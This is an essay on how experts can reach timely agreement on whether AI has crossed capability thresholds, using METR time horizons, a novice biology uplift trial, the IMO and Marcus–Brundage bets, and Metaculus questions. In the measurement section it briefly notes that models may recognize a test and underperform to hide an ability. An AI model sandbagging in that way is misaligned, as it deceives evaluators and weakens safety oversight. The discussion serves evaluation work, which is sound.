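# How experts can agree quickly on whether AI has crossed a capability threshold

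## What a capability threshold is and why experts disagree about it

A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which some action, such as stronger safeguards, should follow. AI developers write thresholds into their safety policies, and governments and researchers tie more and more decisions to them. Thresholds are attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree in advance on what they would do if a model could perform a particular task. But when a model arrives that may or may not be able to perform that task, experts have to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. They often disagree, and developers release better models while the experts are still arguing.

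A threshold for biological weapons might describe a model that gives a person with little laboratory training meaningful help in making such a weapon, and the action might be to release the model only with extra filters and monitoring. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold. When a rule-out fails, it is still unknown whether the model has crossed the threshold. The companies treated that uncertainty as reason enough to act, though they had not shown that their models could help a novice build a weapon.

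The other common example is automated AI research, where a threshold might describe AI that does so much of the work of AI researchers that progress speeds up sharply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explaining most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to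 have crossed the threshold already. Readers cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

Developers mostly set these thresholds themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, noted in its July 2026 report that they do so without standardized evaluation or external verification. An outside expert who doubts a company's conclusion therefore has no common test to cite.

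### Four sources of disagreement

Experts who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold may disagree about what the test measured, whether the test is a good proxy for the capability, what the result implies for later models, or how harmful a false positive or false negative would be. They often argue about these questions as if they were one, even though a fact that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

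One biology trial shows how much experts can disagree about measurement alone. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks modeled on viral rescue, the recovery of infectious virus from genetic material. Some participants could use AI language models, and the rest had only the internet. The trial aimed to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

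Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a bank, then assemble them at the bench. Of the 60 people with AI access who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, about 21% of the 56, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments at once, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 began the bench work with the right fragments and the right method, which raises the completion rate to 41%. That figure is an upper limit, because nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials, and people who choose carefully may also work carefully. Still, the recount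 suggests that a good part of the failure happened at an earlier step, which needed no manual skill and where the models could have helped.

A model's test score also depends on how users and testers set it up. Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance by using tools, prompts or extra training, and poor elicitation makes a strong model look weak. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts, which novices often write, much worse than 2026 models do. The UN panel warns that models may have memorized published answers, which inflates a score, and that they may recognize a test and underperform on it, which hides an ability. It also points out that once leading models score almost perfectly on a test, their scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

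Experts who accept the same score can still disagree about whether the test is a good proxy, meaning a measurable task that stands in for the capability people care about. The best-known disagreement of this kind is about METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original data no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembles real work. Those models and the 30% figure are long out of date, but the objection still stands. METR concedes a version of it in its guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's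 ordinary work.

The time horizon may be a better guide to the pace of progress than to the current level of any given ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, published in November, which used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. This matters for the research threshold because deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research. METR has also found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though at different absolute levels.

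Biologists have the same argument about their own tests. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) asks how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating actual danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

Experts who accept the same result can still disagree about what it implies for models that nobody has tested yet. After the Active Site trial, some people took the null result as confirmation that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, limits what any text-based assistant can do for a novice. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, which supports the second view. However, they did not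 test the newer models with novices in a laboratory, so greater uplift remains a prediction.

Such forecasts go out of date quickly. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Before the end of February, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in early March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a determined skeptic could have pointed to the lower end and said that very little had changed.

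Experts who agree on all of this can still disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *M* the harm from missing a real crossing and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Adding safeguards makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore want safeguards once *p* exceeds 1%, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%. If both put the probability at 10%, the first will recommend safeguards and the second won't, and a listener may well think they disagree about biology. Further testing will bring their recommendations together only if it moves the probability below 1% or above 50%.

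The two example thresholds probably differ here too. A false alarm about biological weapons means refusing some legitimate researchers' questions and perhaps delaying a release. A false alarm about automated research could mean slowing a company's main line of work while its competitors carry on, so companies would probably want stronger evidence before accepting that AI has crossed that threshold.

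### Three things people call consensus

"Consensus" covers at least three kinds of agreement, and they take very different amounts of time to reach.

Experts may agree on a claim, such as that a certain model gives novices real uplift in the laboratory. Most people mean this kind of agreement when they ask what the experts think. To reach it, the experts must settle, or at least set aside, every dispute about measurement and proxies.

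Experts may instead agree on a map of their disagreement, a description both sides accept of what each believes and why. The map includes the cruxes, which are the questions whose answers would change what one or both sides believe. For example, a biologist who stresses tacit knowledge and a colleague who attributes the Active Site trial's result to its old models might agree today that repeating the trial with 2026 models would be informative. They might also write down what result would change each of their minds, though neither has changed position yet.

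Experts may instead agree on a procedure or an action while still disagreeing about the claim itself. They might let a named panel decide, or add safeguards whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 did so without anyone first having to establish that the models were dangerous. METR and Anthropic also agreed on rules for their assessment. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Those rules held even though neither side was confident about what the evidence meant.

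Published documents often mix the three kinds of agreement. The UN panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements, and its members affirm broad agreement with their report without each endorsing every point. A reader who wants to cite such a report as proof that experts agree a threshold has been crossed needs to check which kind of agreement supports the sentence they are citing. Agreement on a procedure may come fastest, but it isn't evidence that the threshold has been crossed, because a panel can follow agreed rules quickly and still get the answer wrong.

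### The evidence dilemma

These disagreements matter more because experts often cannot take their time. AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

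The UN panel uses the same phrase, but mainly to warn that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision. The two-sided version suits thresholds better because it covers the harm from false alarms as well as from misses.

A threshold is partly meant to avoid the dilemma. Policymakers choose the response early, while they have time to think, and apply it only once the evidence comes in. That works if somebody can promptly recognize that it has. If experts need a year to do so, policymakers face the same dilemma again with models that are a year more advanced.

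### How far AI moves while experts deliberate

The delay, called latency, is the time from the first public evidence of a development to a published expert judgment on it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months and latency is *L* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in the meantime.

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI models could handle doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, task length would grow about 3.3 to 8 times during a twelve-month process and about 1.2 to 1.4 times during a two-month one. If experts spent a year on a model that handles two-hour tasks, the leading models would handle tasks of between six and a half and sixteen hours by the time the experts published. To finish before task length doubled, they would have to take less than four to seven months, depending on the rate.

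| Time to reach a judgment | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.1 times | 8 times |

The slow end of the range reflects the longer period from 2019 to 2025, for which METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months. The middle column comes from a chart in the UN panel's report, in which the doubling time falls from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. Nothing in the latest reports suggests slower growth. Newsroom America puts the doubling time in METR's earlier plot at four months and reports that the November 2026 update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. The right-hand columns are therefore the better guide for a process that starts now.

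In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including the tasks that human testers failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a 10% change in the doubling time makes a substantial difference over a year. If *d* is 3.6 or 4.4 months instead of four, the twelve-month factor becomes about 10 or 6.6. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

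The formula is an illustration that assumes a steady trend, but actual progress is less even. In the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, a factor of 2.4, whereas a four-month doubling time would give 1.5. Some of that jump may be noise, because the intervals Cotra reports are wide. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR estimates it is at Anthropic, the doubling time could shorten while the experts deliberate, and the table would then understate the growth.

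An AI system that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, so the doubling time of task length doesn't measure how quickly AI is getting better at helping a novice in a biology laboratory.

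## Writing thresholds and resolution criteria in advance

Experts can save much of that time by agreeing on a resolution criterion before the model exists. This is a written rule for what observation will count as crossing the threshold. When a result comes in, they only have to check whether it meets the criterion.

Without such a rule, each side can pick a definition after seeing the result. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. According to the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then argued from a list of ten tasks in a bet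 he had made, although he had also helped develop a separate definition of AGI. Forrester calls this moving the goalposts, which is a little unfair because Marcus published the ten tasks in December 2024, long before Astra. But he had put his name to two definitions, and nobody had agreed in advance which one would settle the question.

Even a forecaster judging her own forecast can find its wording ambiguous. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch and within the year, a paper fit for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra was ready to say that the milestone had been met. Other people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling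 through 2026* (2026), Cotra accepted that the forecast was ambiguous as worded but thought AI had met it in spirit, since she had mostly had the mathematics in mind. One more sentence in the January forecast, stating whether the mathematics alone would count, would have settled the question.

### The parts of a usable criterion

A usable criterion has seven parts: the capability people care about, a proxy test for it, the elicitation methods testers may use, the passing score, a judge, a deadline, and a rule for ambiguous outcomes. People tend to specify the test and the score but leave the rest for later.

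A threshold that doesn't specify elicitation can be impossible to resolve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on one set of interactive puzzles, at a cost of $26,000, with a "standard harness". A harness is the software around a model, and this one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. If two people had bet on whether a model would reach 60% but hadn't specified the harness, and the score fell to 50% without the notes, both could claim to have won.

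Experts who set a deadline must specify whether the capability has to exist by then or whether somebody has to have demonstrated it, because a company can keep a capable model private for months. They also need to specify a default outcome in case the test never takes place. Otherwise, whoever benefits from delay can choose not to run it.

The judge's job depends on how much the other parts leave open. A judge can quickly check whether testers followed a protocol, but will need longer to decide whether a novel is good enough for a prize, and the loser will find that verdict easier to reject.

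### Rewriting a vague threshold

One possible threshold is "the model gives novices meaningful help toward making a biological weapon". Two opponents could both accept it and still disagree about whether any given result meets it, because "novices" and "meaningful" have no fixed meaning and nobody can test the real task.

A second draft might read: "Novices with the model do twice as well on a harmless laboratory task as novices with only the internet." This is better, but it would count a rise from 1% to 2% and not one from 40% to 75%. The opponents should fix a difference in percentage points and define "do well." For example, if the criterion had been choosing the right DNA fragments, the recount of the Active Site trial would have changed the result. A criterion based on completing the whole task would be harder to dispute.

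A third draft could fix all seven parts. The numbers below are illustrative, and the opponents would have to bargain over them.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Giving people without laboratory training substantial practical help in producing a virus |
| Proxy test | 200 adults with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless task modeled on viral rescue for eight weeks. A lottery gives half of them the model and half only the internet |
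| Elicitation | The developer supplies its strongest released model with the biological safeguards off. Participants get web search and two hours of practice in prompting |
| Score | The completion rate is more than 10 percentage points higher with the model, and the whole 90% confidence interval lies above 10 points |
| Judge | Each side names one biologist, and those two name a third. They rule only on who completed the task and whether the testers followed the protocol |
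| Deadline | The judges publish within 120 days of the model's release. If they have no result by then, the developer acts as if the model had crossed the threshold |
| Ambiguous outcomes | If the whole interval lies below 10 points, the model is ruled out. If the interval includes 10, the developer adds safeguards and the testers repeat the trial once with more people. A second unclear result counts as a crossing |

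The last row will often apply. Suppose 10% of the internet group finish. With 100 people in each group, a 30% completion rate with the model gives a difference of 20 points and an interval of about 11 to 29, which is a crossing. A rate of 12% gives an interval of about −5 to 9, which rules out a crossing. But a rate of 20% gives about 2 to 18, so the result is inconclusive. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the interval's width but make the trial longer and more expensive.

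The default conclusion when a test result is unclear depends on how each side weighs missing a real crossing against declaring a false one, so it's better to negotiate that default before anyone knows whom it will favor.

The opponents can find the remaining gaps in the criterion by inventing some awkward cases and independently writing down a verdict on each. For example, the developer might release a better model in week five, a participant might turn out to have worked in a laboratory, or the model might refuse half the questions even with its safeguards off. If their verdicts differ, they rewrite the criterion and try again. This takes an afternoon or two and is much easier before anyone knows the real result.

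### If-then commitments and tripwires

A criterion establishes only whether something has happened. In AI policy, an if-then commitment also specifies what to do if it has. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they aren't ready. In his running example, X is the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is preventing users from easily getting that help. Karnofsky built on company policies from 2023, when METR promoted the approach and Anthropic published the first such policy.

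Even a skeptic can sign such a commitment, because it requires no action if the capability never arrives. But all the signatories, including the skeptic, would have to recognize the capability if it did arrive.

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) describes tripwires, which are capabilities whose arrival should trigger new protections. One example is the ability to give a novice expert-level advice on making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggested demanding tests, which he called limit evals, that come as close to the tripwire as testers can safely manage. Less demanding tests would show when limit evals had become necessary.

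The form has spread widely since then. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. A few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law, though most remain voluntary. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists if-then commitments among the practical approaches to reducing severe failures, but also calls the world's frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. Developers and governments have adopted if-then commitments faster than they have agreed on how to test whether the "if" condition has been met.

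### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The best-documented criterion agreed between two AI forecasters comes from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researchers who had long disagreed about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt. In November 2021 they looked for something they could test soon and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points, and a gold medal usually takes about five correct solutions.

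*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to work under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for an AI contest. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, but Yudkowsky did not take up that part of the bet.

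Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money on whether an AI would win gold. Christiano later treated his own forecast as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, and offered to credit the winner with the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. A gain of one bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought that was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed that it was unreasonable to prescribe doubling.

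Christiano also wrote down how gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few people who bet on AI do this. Recording these changes in advance ties the narrow result to the larger question before either side has a reason to exaggerate or dismiss the result.

The terms were still unclear about when the AI had to exist. Christiano had written "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, argued about the difference for months in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One thought a new model should count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest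 it entered. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Before that contest, Christiano also posted detailed rules on the Manifold page. The system had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours and submit one final proof for each problem, with no partial credit. A company could not try a hundred systems and report the one that won, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If the grading remained seriously uncertain, he would resolve the market to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. He said several times that he doubted the issue would come up. The rules probably took him an hour or two to write, and they removed most of the possible arguments.

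The contest took place in mid-July 2025. On July 19, OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental language model (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced its own two days later. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which gave them 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs and had to agree unanimously, while the IMO's own coordinators graded Google's.

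Some people were not ready to accept the result. The mathematician Terence Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the contest. He pointed out that a team of students could go from missing bronze to winning gold if their leader gave them more time, let them work together or submitted only their best answers. This is a strong objection to comparing AI systems with each other or with students, but it mattered less to the bet because Christiano had already said which of these advantages he would allow. On the forum page with the original terms, one reader wrote that OpenAI's announcement didn't count yet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it, which was convincing partly because he had lost the bet.

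But Christiano was right about the hardest problem. He had wanted to pick it after seeing the contest but committed to a procedure instead: take problem 6, unless it is geometry, or unless problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra, in which case take problem 3. In 2025 this picked problem 6, which neither model solved. The procedure also mattered in 2024, when a Google system solved problem 6 but failed problem 3. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) recalls that the 2024 system also exceeded the time limit, taking up to three days.

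Other markets on the same contest used different criteria and got different answers. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* required a model already available to the public. Researchers soon reported gold-level answers from such a model with elaborate prompting, but its author did not accept prompts that people might have shaped with knowledge of the solutions. A third market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, depended on two outside competitions to certify the win.

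| Question | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI succeeded | Yes |
| *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* | A model that was public before the contest wins gold | No |
| *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won it | Late trades priced "yes" at 0.1 cents on the dollar |

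Each market followed its own terms, although the titles alone made them seem to contradict each other. A government that had tied a rule to "an AI wins Olympiad gold" would have needed to know which terms it meant.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage tried to cover a much wider range of abilities in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident to break even (20,000 divided by 22,000). They warn readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from the odds.

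The parties will choose a panel of judges together, and the judges may consult anyone and take months. Each of the ten tasks counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. The same broad system should handle the tasks, though it can be tailored somewhat to each. The deadline is a year away, and no task has an official verdict yet.

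| Task | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | How to test whether a system knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality | Which hallucinations are "obvious" |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games to try, and with what harness |
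| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | How many briefs in a row must be clean |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | How hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Literary taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Taste again, and how much human help to allow |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize |
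| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | How much background the 20 test papers may rely on |

Some recent evidence bears on a few of these tasks. Cotra's August review says a Claude model finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but AI agents were still well below top human players at *Slay the Spire 2*. Neither result shows that AI can pick up almost any new game in a few hours. The formally checked proofs from the summer make the discovery and proof-conversion tasks look much closer to being achieved than they did in 2024, although proving a new theorem in a formal language is different from translating an arbitrary published paper. Cotra also called AI agents' writing poor, which counts against Brundage's side on the book and screenplay tasks.

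Those literary tasks are the least objective, and they may decide the bet. Brundage can lose only two of the ten tasks, so he must win at least one of the three on books, screenplays and discoveries, and if he loses both literary tasks he must win all the others. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and a reader of the original post made much the same complaint about those three.

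Soon after the bet, 54 forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus himself predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Even that forecast is hard to score because the judges have issued no interim rulings. Marcus and Brundage could easily fix this by having the panel publish a provisional view every six months.

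They have at least been willing to amend the terms while the outcome is open. The mathematics task, now the clearest on the list, originally covered arbitrary proofs from the literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields, all relying on mathematics that is already in formal libraries or close to it, and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20.

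### Metaculus's questions on general AI

In January 2020 Metaculus opened a question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The original title used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which implied much more than the criteria required. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.

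Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the resolution rule, under which either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people contest the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The harder companion question, on the first "general" AI system, adds physical work such as assembling a model car. Manifold Markets' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question, shows that such a committee can also resolve it without a demonstration or a statement.

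Both questions were still open in late October 2026, when Metaculus showed a median date of September 3, 2027 for the weaker system and November 8, 2030 for the stronger one. In mid-2025, the median for the weaker system had been February 7, 2027. Forecasters therefore moved their date for "weakly general" AI about seven months later during a period when AI improved a great deal.

The forecasters were probably reacting to the fact that nobody has much reason to run this particular set of tests, rather than becoming more skeptical about AI. The Loebner contest no longer takes place. Companies train models on huge amounts of web text, so it would be hard for them to show that it included fewer than ten SAT exams. The forecasters have to predict when someone will meet some rather outdated formal requirements, and newspapers quote the answer as a date for AGI. The Marcus–Brundage bet avoids this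 problem by counting a task if AI could do it at a reasonable cost, but this leaves the judges with more to decide.

### A scored checklist for AGI

Experts can also avoid relying on a single yes-or-no event by scoring AI against a checklist. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, proposed one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their checklist has ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, drawn from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each area is worth up to 10% of the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

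The profile of scores is more useful than the total. Two experts who disagree about AGI can use it to find that they disagree only about memory, which is much easier to investigate. The total is easier to misread, because a system with perfect scores in nine areas and no ability to store new memories would get 90% yet be useless for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. Equal weights are simple, but there's no obvious reason why a point for speed should count as much as a point for reasoning.

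A theory of human intelligence may also be the wrong guide to AI. Psychologists found its categories by studying how abilities vary together among people, but AI systems can excel at hard problems and fail at simple ones in combinations that people rarely show. This matters more for a capability threshold than the choice of weights does. A model that scores 60% on this checklist could be able to help someone build a weapon, while one that scores 95% could not. The Huang–Marcus argument shows another limit, because even an author of the checklist did not rely on it alone in response to an announcement that AGI had arrived.

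### Can AI meet the criterion without the capability?

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that AI may satisfy the wording without having the ability that people cared about. The Olympiad gold medal is a good example. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. In May, a Google language model had already solved a problem rated 30, and the specialized system of 2024 had solved one rated 40. The medal was therefore almost no evidence about whether AI could solve harder problems than before.

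Epoch AI grants that the models showed new reliability by producing five complete proofs with one submission each, in a field where computers can't easily check ordinary written arguments. Its researchers could still call the gold medal uninformative without seeming to change their standards after the fact, because before the contest they had published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which separated results that would generate hype from results that would be informative.

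Readers of the bet foresaw the problem in 2022. One of them, a former IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of another contest, pointed out that the five easiest problems of 2015 were mostly of kinds that suit machines. A dedicated program might have scored 35 points on them with no hope of solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025 the AI systems also scored 35 and failed the combinatorics in problem 6, although they were language models and not dedicated programs.

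Allowing several attempts makes this worse. Christiano estimated that an AI limited to the machine-friendly kinds of problem could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one gold in four contests is 1 − 0.9⁴ to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 34% to 59%. An AI that could not solve hard combinatorics problems would therefore have had roughly an even chance of meeting the criterion if it had entered all four contests.

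The choice of criteria also introduces bias. Cotra notes that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Developers can train a model on anything they can specify and grade, so AI will tend to meet a list of precise criteria before it acquires the messier abilities the list stands for. Criteria can also be met late, as with Metaculus's question, where the capability may arrive years before anyone completes the test.

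The usual reply is to use several proxies, such as tests, and a named judge. Suppose a model that has the dangerous capability passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 30% of the time. If experts start at a 20% probability that the model has the capability, one pass raises this to 43%, and passes on three independent tests of the same quality raise it to 87%. But if all three tests share a flaw, for example because the developer trained the model on similar puzzles, the second and third passes add no information and the probability stays at 43%. Three tests that all involve well-specified computer tasks probably provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than three. For biological weapons, a written exam, an expert review of the model's advice and a laboratory trial would be a better mix.

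Requiring a pass on every test also misses more capable models. A capable model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all three only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Accepting two passes out of three would catch 97% of capable models but would also flag 22% of harmless ones. Marcus and Brundage chose eight out of ten for a similar reason, so that one odd task would not decide the result.

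A judge can correct for flaws that nobody foresaw, such as an unusually easy set of problems. But the more freedom the judge has to do this, the more the losing side can blame the judge. Metaculus lets the question's author choose both of the other voters, which seems a weak arrangement when money or regulation is at stake. A panel that both sides choose is better. The best judge may be someone with a stake in the opposite answer, as Christiano had, but a government can't count on finding someone that honest.

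### Fast verdicts and meaningful ones

The Olympiad criterion produced a public result within days because the contest had a fixed date, a fixed set of problems and a known cutoff. But it measured how well AI could do school mathematics under time pressure. Christiano had warned in advance that it would provide little evidence about the deeper dispute, which was over whether progress would be gradual or abrupt, and that he and Yudkowsky had failed to find a better question they disagreed about. When the result came, one commenter admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

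The Marcus–Brundage tasks come closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but the judges may need months after the end of 2027 to rule on them. The laboratory trial described above falls somewhere in between. It would bear directly on uplift, but it takes up to 120 days, long enough for task length to double at the recent pace.

Experts can get some of the speed of a quick test and some of the accuracy of a slow trial by using the two in sequence, much as Karnofsky proposed with his cheap tests and limit evals. Every new model takes the quick test, and any model that passes gets temporary safeguards. The result of the slow trial then determines whether the safeguards stay. With the error rates above, the quick test would catch nine out of ten dangerous models within days, but it would also put unnecessary safeguards on three out of ten harmless ones for about four months. A developer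 may find that burden too high, but it can calculate the burden and argue about it before it has a model to release.

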